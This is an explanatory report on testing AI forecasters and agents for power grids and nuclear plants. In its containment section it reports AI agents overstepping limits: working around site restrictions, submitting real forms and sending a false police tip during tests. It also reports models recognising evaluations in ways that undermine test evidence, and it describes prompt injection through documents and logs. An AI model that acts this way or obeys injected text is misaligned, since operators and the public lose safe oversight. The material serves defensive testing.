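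The pattern of failures also affects the uncertainty in the failure rate. If all 500 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 1.1% to 3.6%. But agent A's five failures at one task are effectively a single finding, so its result is closer to 2 failures among 100 tasks, which gives an interval of 0.6% to 7.0%. Narrowing that interval would require more tasks rather than more runs of the same ones.

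Small error rates compound over a long job. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without error is sⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 98% of steps completes five in a row about 90% of the time, 20 about 67% of the time and 50 about 36% of the time. To complete 20 steps 95% of the time, it would have to succeed at 99.74% of steps. Testers would need about 1,170 steps in a row without an error to demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence.

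Real steps are rarely independent. If errors cluster in a few difficult jobs, more jobs will finish without errors than the formula predicts. Checks along the way can also raise the 20-step figure, from 67% to about 82% if software caught half of the errors and the agent corrected them. Testers should therefore measure complete jobs as well as single steps.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on research and customer-service tasks, five times per task. They turned the models' randomness setting to zero where they could, but results still varied between runs, possibly because of factors such as load on the vendor's servers. All the models had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the same request was worded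 differently. The distributor should therefore write each task in several ways, including in the shorthand that control-room staff use.

### Results on grid, plant and control tasks

*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 questions about simulated power equipment. Each model had to find the relevant manuals, fault reports and hourly readings, with at most 50 tool calls and five minutes per question. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 74.2% across three kinds of task, with a 95% interval of 69.5% to 78.7%. The table shows the share of completely correct answers for four of the models.

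| Model | Following one device after an inspection | Rechecking a fault rule | Comparing several devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.0% | 88.9% | 48.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.0% | 96.7% | 13.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 86.7% | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 48.3% | 85.6% | 2.7% |

A distributor that tested only the second kind of task would choose GLM-5.3, which would then fail at most comparisons. Kimi-K3 retrieved about 68% of the evidence it needed for the comparisons but rarely combined it into a complete answer. These scores are evidence that an operator has to test each kind of task separately. They do not mark the current limit, because developers have released stronger models since the tests in September 2026.

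The strongest agents do much better on compact calculations. On Trashchenkov's 41 tasks, which include fault currents and relay settings, the two best agents averaged 0.97 out of 1 on the published cases and at least 0.99 on fresh ones. Cheaper or open models, which operators may prefer for cost or confidentiality, scored between 0.44 and 0.93. Their errors included a fault current a thousand times too small. Each agent tried each case only once, so the scores do not measure how much answers vary between attempts.

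Nuclear operators often cannot send plant documents to an outside vendor. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) therefore tests an open model that runs on a single workstation. The test used 14 past exams on reactor fundamentals from the US regulator, each with a pass mark of 80%. The unmodified model answered 52% of questions correctly and passed none of the exams. After further training on worked answers, and with handbooks to search, it answered 79.8% correctly and passed eight. A borderline candidate would be expected to do about as well, since someone with a true level of exactly 80% would pass a 50-question exam about 58% of the time. The exams do not cover site-specific rules or emergency procedures.

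*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on writing programs for the small computers that run industrial machinery, then ran those programs in simulated plants. Some programs passed an initial check of their format and connections but failed in the simulation. The paper counts task failures and safety violations separately, and operators should do the same, because a program can complete its task while breaking a safety rule. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) tested five models on choosing commands for a production system. On routine cases covered by written procedures, they were right between 34% and 100% of the time. Further training raised the lowest score to 61%, which is still far too low for routine work without supervision.

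### Hostile text and excess permissions

An agent that reads manuals, emails and alarm logs takes in text from many people, any of whom might hide instructions in it. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) points out that industrial language tools often read existing documents to write new ones, so a successful prompt injection can affect later technical work. Attackers can also place instructions in security logs, which record text that outsiders send. According to *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), models in commercial use now resist most direct injections, so a test that contains only blatant commands will probably give a reassuring result and miss weaknesses to subtler injections.

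The distributor's testers could run each task with a clean document and again with one containing a harmless planted instruction, such as to add a particular code word to the report. They would repeat this for every kind of text the agent reads and count how often the code word appears. They should also count how often the agent abandons its proper task, because an injection that only stops the work can still delay a repair. Some altered documents contain no instruction. If someone changes a transformer's rating in a manual from 20 to 24 megawatts, an agent that reads the manual correctly will still produce a dangerous plan. The defence is to check the document's origin and compare the rating with a second record.

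Permission tests show what the agent could do if it ignored its instructions. The distributor's agent needs to read forecasts and manuals and to save drafts, but not to issue orders or reach the switching system. Testers can log in with the agent's account and try each forbidden action. These tests need few repetitions because ordinary access controls allow or block the same actions every time. Trashchenkov similarly argues that the barrier keeping agents away from answer keys has to be built into the system, because nothing compels an agent to obey a written rule.

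In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to critical systems, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Drafting repair orders is arguably already a sensitive task, since a tired engineer can approve a bad draft that leads to a power cut. The distributor could start with an agent that only finds the relevant pages of a manual.

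### Retesting when the model changes

The distributor should record the versions of the model, its instructions, its tools and the software that runs it. In Trashchenkov's tests, the model GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 in one agent program and 0.44 in another. A change to any of these parts can therefore invalidate earlier results, even if the model stays the same.

Small changes in reliability take many runs to detect. Testers need roughly 1,100 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate has doubled from 2% to 4%. A practical compromise is to run 50 tasks every night, which would reveal a jump in the failure rate to 20% almost at once, and to repeat the whole suite before accepting a new version. The nightly runs are especially useful when a vendor changes a hosted model without notice, although the distributor should also require notice in its contract.

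### Testing weaknesses together

In their August 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues propose five criteria for judging whether a safeguard will work in critical infrastructure. The review focuses on frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose models and the agents built on them.

| Criterion | What an operator needs to know |
|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | How long it takes from the first unsafe behaviour until staff have contained it, including the time to interpret alerts and approve action |
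| Explainability and interpretability | Whether staff can tell from the output when to trust, override or escalate it |
| Adversarial robustness | Whether the system stays acceptably safe under several kinds of attack and stress at once |
| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Where each model, dataset and document source came from, and how to remove a bad one |
| Incident response | Whether staff can isolate the AI, preserve its inputs and outputs, and keep the service running |

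The third criterion departs furthest from usual practice. Researchers mostly test one weakness at a time, but Thapa and colleagues call for "compositional robustness", which means safety when weaknesses interact. They describe a grid operator whose AI assistant draws on a compromised document and recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. Staff who are short of time and tired of alarms accept the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure.

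Testing the agent and the staff separately can badly underestimate this risk. Suppose a false manual leads the distributor's agent to produce a dangerous plan in 5% of runs, and staff reject 90% of such plans on a quiet day. About 0.5% of runs then end with an approved dangerous plan. In a storm exercise with constant alarms, the agent produces a dangerous plan in 8% of runs and staff reject only half of them, so 4% of runs end with an approved dangerous plan, eight times as many. Testing the agent alone or the staff on a quiet day would not reveal that figure.

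The criteria do not include pass marks, and Thapa and colleagues say they are not a complete compliance framework. An operator cannot test every combination of conditions, but it can start with a few that are likely to happen together, such as a storm, an outdated document and a short-staffed shift.

### AI that staff use without approval

None of these tests covers tools the operator does not know about. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, June 2026) reports interviews with 32 senior staff at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations. All but one of the organisations reported unapproved use of AI, and one participant estimated that close to 80% or 90% of people were doing it. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft reports, look up regulations or write code. Participants knew of no unapproved agents and no major incidents.

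Some staff had uploaded engineering drawings and confidential documents to these chatbots. At one organisation, software that detects data leaving the network raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Untested answers can also enter an operator's records, which is a less visible problem. If an engineer at the distributor pastes a chatbot's summary of a maintenance procedure into the official manual, the approved agent may later treat it as fact, and nobody will have logged its source.

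Interviews with managers probably undercount the most local practices, and managers may not see agents on personal devices. The one organisation that reported no unapproved use credited early blocking, but several others warned that blocking moves use to private phones, where the organisation cannot observe it. Many organisations preferred to offer an approved tool and monitor the rest. Vendors made this harder by switching on AI features in software already approved for staff. The distributor can add these features to its inventory and ask authors to mark any AI-drafted text in technical documents.

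### Containing the test environment

Testing an agent can cause harm if its tools reach real systems. In October 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, in tests and in the company's internal use. Some of the sites belonged to government agencies, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026), and one model sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic considered these actions less severe than earlier incidents, but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

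Other incidents stemmed more from mistakes in setting up the test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left an evaluation connected to the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes a model that ran code on an outside service during a test that a configuration error had made unsolvable. Before starting a test, testers should therefore confirm that the task has a solution and that its connections are closed.

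The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after a separate incident in which agents acted against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming, including tighter control of internet access and live monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now has software that blocks unexpected internet access during a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

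The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, giving it few permissions and short-lived passwords, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance is mainly for tests of cyber skills and does not cover agents in service, but the same precautions suit any test in which an agent has real tools or credentials.

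For the distributor, this means testing the agent on a copy of the order system that cannot reach repair crews, with a dummy mailbox and no connection to the OT network. Testers should also time the emergency stop. If the agent acts every two seconds and the stop takes 30 seconds to work, the agent will take about 15 more actions after the decision to halt.

### Models that recognise tests

A well-contained test can still give misleading results if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the model before it. Its output revealed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers cannot rely on a model's output to detect it. The figures may differ for models Anthropic has released since.

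Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that a model's awareness of being tested undermines the evidence from evaluations, because the model could appear harmless in a test and act differently in service. For example, if an agent breaks no rules in 1,000 independent runs, its true violation rate is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. If the model recognises the test in 800 of those runs, and only the other 200 represent its behaviour in service, the upper limit rises to about 1.5%.

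That is the worst case, since a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way. Awareness probably matters less for ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a transformer's rating, than for whether an agent follows rules that get in the way of its task. The distributor can make its tests more realistic by using real past requests, and compare the results with shadow running. If rule violations are more common in shadow running, it should stop relying on the test figure. Monitoring the agent in service is another check, although the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Access controls that keep the agent away from the switching system work whether or not the model recognises a test.

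## How are the results documented?

People outside the test team have to use the results of tests on forecasters, fallbacks and agents, often months later. The manager who approves a system, the engineer who retrains it and the investigator who looks into a failure all need to know what the testers did and under what conditions.

### The test report

A usable test report contains enough detail for another tester to repeat the work and for a planner to see where the results stop applying. The hypothetical distributor's report on its forecaster might look like this.

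| Item | Entry for the forecaster |
|---|---|
| System version | Version 4 of the model, with the versions of its data software and consistency check |
| Data | One year of records the developers had not seen, and a replay of the six-day heatwave, both using weather forecasts as issued at the time |
| Conditions | −5°C to 30°C and at least 95% of meters reporting; heatwave reported separately |
| Attacker assumed | Can change temperatures from three of 20 stations by up to 2°C; knows the consistency check; cannot alter meters |
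| Results | Average error 3.0% (95% interval 2.7% to 3.3%), against 5.0% for the old method |
| Failures found | 9% error at 40 rural substations; 7.2% average error in the heatwave; one forecast 9% too low under attack |
| Limits of use | Next-day planning only; old method outside the tested conditions |

The report should list every test in the approved plan and explain any that the testers skipped, because 12 passed tests mean much less if the testers ran 30 and reported the best 12. It should also justify the choice of measures. The Alan Turing Institute report *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) asks suppliers to explain why they chose each performance measure and why they split the results into particular groups.

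### Cards, registers, lists and logs

Operators keep several other records alongside the test report, and each leaves out something that another contains.

| Record | Contents | Main use | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Purpose, parts, suppliers, results and limits, in summary | Briefing managers and comparing products | Why the results justify the use |
| Risk register | Each risk, its owner, the planned remedy and its progress | Keeping track of unfinished work | Risks nobody has thought of |
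| AI bill of materials | Models, datasets and software, with versions and origins | Finding every system that contains a bad component | Whether the components work well |
| Operating log | Inputs, outputs, alarms and staff decisions in service | Investigating failures and detecting drift | Conditions that have not yet occurred |
| Assurance case | Claims, reasoning, evidence and doubts | Deciding whether a stated use is acceptable | Most of the raw data |

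System cards grew out of model cards, which briefly describe a single model. Powell and Oswald's template has six parts: a summary, the system's purpose and legal basis, its supply chain, its performance and security, ethical considerations, and plans for review. It includes a question about why the organisation prefers AI to a non-algorithmic method, and different people complete and assess the card. Powell and Oswald designed the template for national security bodies that buy AI from outside suppliers, but many infrastructure operators also buy AI this way.

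Existing model cards often don't separate claims from evidence. A government official told Powell and Oswald that people could simply write an opinion on a model card. An operator can reduce this problem by requiring each statement on the card to link to a numbered test result, and by treating any statement without a link as a claim by the seller.

An AI bill of materials extends the software list described earlier to models and datasets. If the distributor's weather supplier discovers that one station read 3°C too high for two years, the distributor can look up which models were trained on those readings. The list should also include a cryptographic hash for each file, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. A matching hash shows that the model in service is the one the testers examined, but not that it was free of backdoors when they tested it.

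### How an assurance case works

Even with a complete set of records, readers must still judge whether the evidence is sufficient. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that judgement so that other people can challenge it. A safety case is an assurance case about safety, and UK nuclear operators commonly build theirs from claims, arguments and evidence.

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the forecaster's average error is at most 3.5% within its validated range". The evidence is the measured average error of 3.0%. The argument gives the reasons this measurement supports the claim: the test year resembled the years in which staff will use the forecaster, and the developers had not seen that year's data. Without the argument, a reader might not notice that an unusually mild test year would weaken the conclusion even if the measurement was correct. The case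 also includes its context, such as the version and intended use, and any assumptions it does not try to prove.

Reviewers can doubt each part of this structure. They might find a counterexample to the claim, such as a month with a 6% error. They might doubt the evidence because the testers used recorded temperatures instead of forecasts. Or they might accept the measurement but reject the reasoning because the winter was mild. Engineers call these doubts "defeaters". A good case records each one, with the evidence that resolved it or a statement that it remains open.

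Doubts about individual claims also add up. If a top claim depends on five lower claims, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. These percentages are usually judgements, so a reviewer learns more from the list of open doubts than from a single confidence score for the whole case.

Large assurance cases are hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw them as trees. In Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of doing this, a "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" is the method for dividing it into smaller claims, and a "solution" is a piece of evidence.

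### AMLAS: a case for a learned component

The University of York's AMLAS method, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, has developers build the safety case as they build the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and 17 activities. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a template for one section of the argument that is filled in with the system's details. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs.

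| Stage | What the team does | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Works out what the wider system needs from the component | Detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames; report a false sign in under 1% of frames; locate signs to within 1.2 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Turns those needs into measures of performance and robustness | A detection score of at least 0.90, including in set levels of rain, fog and glare |
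| 3. Data | Checks relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness | Remove German signs not used in the UK; add artificial images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and records the reasons for each choice | Choose between passing models by weighing missed signs against false ones |
| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model independently on data kept from its developers | Include many hard cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and poor light |
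| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model and tests it in the wider system | Check that the detector still meets its requirements in the car |

The step from the first stage to the second is easy to get wrong. The detection score, mean average precision, combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real and how accurately it locates the signs. A score of 0.90 does not by itself show that the model finds signs in 95% of frames, because good results on one part can offset poor results on another. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the team to show that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements.

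AMLAS covers only the learned component and relies on engineers having already set the right safety requirements for it. A safety case for the forecaster could prove that no substation's error exceeds 8% without showing that 8% is safe. The method also requires a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians, lists 34 separate items of safety evidence. A small operator could keep the six stages but combine many of the documents.

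Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, so it suits the forecaster but not a language model. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error. The paper demonstrates the adapted method on a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without running out of energy, so an operator would still have to find out how well it works for a real battery or pump.

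### A case in which one claim fails

The distributor's top claim is that version 4 of its forecaster is acceptable for planning repairs and spare capacity at all 400 substations, within the validated range. The table shows the main parts of the case.

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The requirements are adequate | Limits agreed by engineers and control-room staff before testing | New heat pumps may reduce spare capacity | Supported; review each year |
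| B1. Average error is at most 3.5% and below the old method's | 3.0% against 5.0% | The test covers only one winter | Supported |
| B2. Average error stays within 3.5% when 5% of meters fail at random | 3.3% | Real failures may affect one district | Supported for random failures only |
| B3. Average error is at most 8% at every substation | 9% at 40 rural substations | None needed; the result contradicts the claim | Failed |
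| C. The forecaster will continue to meet the requirements | Weekly error checks; repeat tests after retraining | A network-wide average may hide a local decline | Supported if staff also check each substation |

The top claim needs all five lower claims, so it fails with B3, however good the average in B1.

The distributor can improve the model and test it again on fresh data, or it can narrow its claim. If it uses the old method at the 40 rural substations and the forecaster at the other 360, where the error is 2.33%, the overall error would be about 2.6% ((40 × 5 + 360 × 2.33) ÷ 400), which is lower than if it used the forecaster everywhere. The distributor has assumed that the old method's error at rural substations is 5%, so the narrower claim needs its own evidence. The distributor also has to show that planners will never receive the forecaster's figures for those sites.

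Narrowing the use after a test is legitimate, but raising the limit from 8% to 9% would turn a failure into a pass without making anyone safer. The reviewer should still confirm the narrower claim on new data, since some substations may have passed by luck. The senior manager then decides what to allow.

### The 2023 nuclear sandbox

The UK's nuclear regulators have used mock assurance cases to find out what evidence they would need for AI. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes their pilot as the world's first regulatory sandbox in the nuclear sector. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* gives the detailed account. Adelard wrote a mock safety, security and environmental case for each of two applications, and regulators, operators and other specialists then examined the most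 difficult parts in workshops.

The mock cases divided the top claim much as the distributor's case does. Their three claims were that the requirements were adequate, that the system met them at the start and that it would continue to meet them. This division is useful for AI because good test results before launch support only the second claim.

One application would use AI to help find defects in plant structures. Human inspectors detect about 90% of these defects. The AI might advise inspectors where to look, or it might be allowed to cancel inspections it classified as unnecessary. The other application would control robot arms handling highly radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox. The AI might stop a human operator from making a dangerous movement, or it might carry out whole tasks under remote supervision.

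The group concluded that nobody could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component. Where a failure could have serious consequences, it advised designers to set the AI's probability of failure to 1. Suppose a conventional force limiter fails to stop one in every 1,000 dangerous arm movements. If designers assume that the AI makes a dangerous movement every time, the remaining risk is 1 in 1,000 per movement. Assuming a 1% error rate for the AI would let them claim 1 in 100,000, but they could not substantiate that rate, and the calculation also assumes that the AI and the limiter fail independently.

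For the glovebox, this approach changed the physical design. The group decided that the key step towards autonomous operation was a container strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault. That removes the need to prove that the AI will never strike the wall.

The group also recommended keeping the algorithm fixed and controlling any modification, and doubted that systems that keep learning in service could be justified on safety grounds. It found that an operator moving a model to a new task should assume the old training data are inadequate unless it can show otherwise. The two applications raised such different problems that the group favoured broad principles over detailed rules.

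### The 2025–26 nuclear sandbox

The later project, which lasted seven months, used more detailed proposals from four nuclear organisations. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two uses of computer vision, one for welds and one for nuclear waste. All the models learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards.

Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is responsible for Hinkley Point C, want AI to make the first check of weld radiographs. A radiographer would review every film on which the AI found a defect that needs action, but only occasionally look at those it cleared. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting such defects, shown with 95% confidence. Testers could show this with 29 defects if the AI misses none (0.9²⁹ is about 0.05), or with 46 if it misses one.

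Good manufacturing produces few defects, so it is hard to find enough examples. ONR says developers should consider early whether artificial data or data from other applications would be suitable. The developers had also left normal welds out of both the training and test images. Such a test cannot measure false alarms, since a model that labelled every weld defective would find all 29 defects.

The human check also has to catch defects that a model meeting the 90% target can miss. If a site had 50 unacceptable defects, a model that just met the target would clear about five. A radiographer who looked at a random tenth of the cleared films would have only about a 41% chance of seeing any of the five.

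Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services proposed the waste applications. In one, AI would analyse video of falling drops of sludge, estimate how runny the sludge is and advise staff how far to fill a storage container. The developers' preliminary aim was to classify at least two out of three drops correctly, but they had not yet created the training data.

In the other, AI would pick out particular waste items by sight, and a conventional gamma detector would then check their radioactivity. The existing manual process puts no items in the wrong waste category, and the operators want to match that while working faster. The AI's detection performance was about 80%. As ONR describes the process, the gamma detector checks the items the AI has identified, so it would not correct a missed item. Safety therefore depends heavily on where unidentified items go. A miss mainly costs money if the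 item stays with the more hazardous waste, but it could be dangerous if the item goes with the less hazardous waste.

ONR's technical annex sets out findings that apply beyond these two uses:

- **Skills.** Operators need people who understand both the AI and the plant, and they have to plan for staff losing skills as they rely on it more.
- **Suppliers.** A vendor's intellectual property may limit the evidence an operator receives, but the operator remains legally accountable.
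- **Errors.** The balance between missed defects and false alarms belongs in the requirements, because each type creates different risks and extra work.
- **Alternatives.** Operators should compare the AI with other options over the plant's whole life, although there is little real-world data for such comparisons.
- **Early use.** Operators can start with strict controls and relax them as evidence accumulates, which is easier if they design the plant to allow it.

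The annex also says that not every change requires complete revalidation, which seems to conflict with Adelard's advice. Operators can resolve much of this conflict by separating changes to the model from changes to the system around it. Retraining the model still requires the full set of tests, but after a change of camera, an impact assessment might show that only the image tests need repeating.

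ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with the existing rules. UK nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves operators to show how they meet them, and ONR concluded that this suits AI better than detailed rules would. But the ideas were at an early stage, and ONR says it had limited information. It also says the document is not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team would assess any real application. An operator could use the findings to plan its evidence, but could not cite them as approval.

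### The international RegLab exercise

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs a similar project, RegLab, with participants from several countries. Its first full cycle ran from August to October 2025 and studied AI that monitors plant data in real time for anomalies (OECD NEA, 2025). About 30 regulators, operators and technologists attended a workshop in Toronto, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

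Participants developed a mock case that also covered safeguards, the controls that prevent the diversion of nuclear material. The main findings in OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* are that developers need well-governed, representative data and that being able to explain an AI's output is not enough to justify a use with serious safety consequences. Such uses still need defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) gives the example of checking AI output against fixed rules or a physics model.

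The UK and international exercises reached similar conclusions about extra layers of protection. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because ONR took part in both and the 2023 pilot helped inspire the international project. The UK project examined operators' own proposals, which included targets and workflows, while RegLab used a hypothetical case. RegLab's main contribution was bringing regulators from different countries into the discussion. It recommends working groups to write guidance on testing, data and the practical limits of AI, which suggests that participants considered existing guidance insufficient.

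### Do assurance cases argue for a conclusion already reached?

A well-known warning about safety cases is the loss of an RAF Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. They left many hazards unresolved and missed the serious fire risk. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

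Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more general criticism in a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in regulation. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She argued that safety analysis should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. The objection applies to AMLAS, whose patterns start from the claim that the component meets its requirements. A team under pressure can fill in every blank in a pattern without seriously asking whether the claim is true. Powell and Oswald heard a similar concern in their interviews, that assurance can become rubber-stamping and create false confidence.

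Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case was badly made, and Haddon-Cave recommended improving such cases rather than abandoning them. He wanted them to be short and proportionate, and proposed the name "risk cases" to change what their writers look for. A written argument also gives critics something specific to challenge. In the 2023 sandbox, the group called for a stronger container after examining the glovebox case. However, better writing and a new name do not remove the incentive to reach a favourable conclusion.

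A more direct response is to make the search for defeaters part of the method. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed "eliminative argumentation", in which confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and eliminate them. In Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0*, assessors also look for defeaters and record them. In AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues want the people who gather verification data to have an "adversarial mindset" and to be independent of the developers.

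The distributor can test how well its own reviewers find errors by planting some in a copy of the case, such as a result from the wrong model version. Suppose it plants five, and the reviewers find four of them along with eight genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the case contains about ten genuine errors (8 ÷ 0.8), so about two remain. Genuine errors are probably harder to find, which would mean more than two remain. A team that finds only one of the five planted errors should not approve the case.

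These methods address Leveson's criticism only if reviewers have the time and authority to stop a project. There is also little experimental evidence on whether assurance cases lead to safer decisions than other methods. An operator should therefore use the assurance case to organise and challenge its tests, and keep doing separate hazard analysis.

### Openness and secrecy

A thorough assurance case can also help an attacker. The distributor's full report identifies the three weather stations that can distort a forecast most, the threshold of the consistency check and the substation with the least spare capacity. If the distributor published all this, an intruder would not have to find it out independently. But if it told nobody, other operators with the same model would remain exposed, and outsiders could not check whether the distributor had tested properly.

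Powell and Oswald report that suppliers often also withhold information to protect trade secrets, and they propose contract terms that require suppliers to share it. For sensitive systems, they suggest that at least one person from the supplier should have security clearance so that both sides can speak openly. An operator that still cannot obtain the evidence should record the gap as an open doubt, because a test that nobody on its side has seen cannot support a claim.

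The distributor can prepare different versions of the report for different readers. The independent reviewer and the regulator need the full report. Control-room staff need to know every limit on the system's use, including weaknesses that affect their decisions, but not how to carry out an attack. Other operators with the same product need enough detail to check their own systems for a flaw, and a trusted sector group can share that detail with them before the flaw becomes public.

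A public summary could report that tampering with weather data can make a substation's forecast about 9% too low, and that the distributor keeps spare capacity for this. The station names and the alarm threshold can stay confidential. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold the results for rural customers. An attacker gains little from learning that the average error at rural substations is 9%, while the customers served by those substations have a direct interest in knowing it.

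## What do operators do with the results?

Once the test report and assurance case are complete, an operator can do more than accept or reject the system. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The system met every limit for its whole intended use | A leak detector finds enough leaks in every zone |
| Approve for a narrower use | It failed only in places or conditions that staff can exclude | A crack detector works by day but not at night |
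| Require a human decision | A person can catch its errors in the time available | An engineer confirms each proposed pump shutdown |
| Retrain | Testers know the cause and have data that could correct it | The training data contain too few old pumps |
| Add a monitor | A simple check would catch the dangerous errors | A fixed limit blocks any command that would overfill a tank |
| Reject | An established method does the job as well, or nobody can limit the harm | A fault predictor misses more failures than the yearly inspection |
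| Withdraw | A system in service no longer meets its limits | A vendor's update doubles the false alarms |

Operators can combine several of these. Requiring a human decision is the easiest to misuse, because it takes little effort to adopt on paper. Operators can rely on it to protect the service only if exercises show that staff reject bad outputs. Retraining produces a new version, which needs its own decision.

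### Who signs

The senior manager who answers for the service should sign to accept the risk, because that person controls the budget for staff and spare capacity and will have to explain any failure. Plant engineers confirm the limits, and security staff confirm the threat model. The independent reviewer records agreement or objections but does not accept the risk, since a reviewer who approved the system would later have to criticise their own decision. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a paper from the UK technology trade association techUK, lists clear ownership of AI risk "end to end" among the areas that need attention.

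The signed record should list the AI's version, its permitted use, the conditions and the unresolved doubts. It should also have an expiry date, because otherwise the approval will continue by default as the plant changes. Anyone on shift should be able to stop using the AI without a signature, but restarting it should require one.

### When production needs conflict with test results

Suppose the hypothetical forecaster fails its test at the 40 rural substations a week before the main repair season. The maintenance director wants to use it at every substation, because better forecasts would let crews do more work. Delay would mean less work gets done, but urgency does not reduce the forecaster's error at the rural substations. The manager should first look for a way to meet the need without the part that failed, such as using the forecaster only at the other 360.

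If that is not enough, the manager can grant a temporary exception. The record should state which limit the system breaks, what extra protection staff will provide and when the exception ends, and it should include the reviewer's objection. The limit should stay the same, so that the system still counts as failing at the next review. CISA tells operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems but leaves them to decide who may overrule them. That person should not be responsible for meeting the project's deadline.

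The same conflict arises when staff need to switch off a system already in use. PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, told Parliament that operators without a fallback have an incentive to keep a compromised system running rather than face a blackout. This argument does not depend on the group's wider aims. An operator that keeps its fallback in working order can switch the system off when its own limits require it.

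### How operators can set limits

A limit should depend on what an error would do to the service. Suppose a substation draws 20 megawatts and has 2 megawatts, or 10%, to spare. The distributor decides that demand may exceed the forecast by more than this on at most one day in 100. If the errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, the calculation has two steps:

1. One day in 100 corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, so the standard deviation can be at most 10% ÷ 2.33, or 4.3%.
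2. The average absolute error on a normal curve is about 0.8 standard deviations, so it can be at most 3.4%.

This is close to the distributor's limit of 3.5%. By the same calculation, spare capacity should be about three times the average error (2.33 ÷ 0.8 = 2.9). An average error of 5% requires about 15% spare capacity, and 8% requires about 23%. The distributor's limit of 8% at any one substation is reasonable only where the substation has that 23%. Adding this condition after the tests is legitimate because it makes the limit stricter.

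Large forecast errors are often more common than a normal curve predicts, so the distributor should check the rule against its worst recorded days. It also has to decide whether one day in 100 is good enough. With repairs under way at ten substations every day, that rate would mean calling back a crew about once every ten days.

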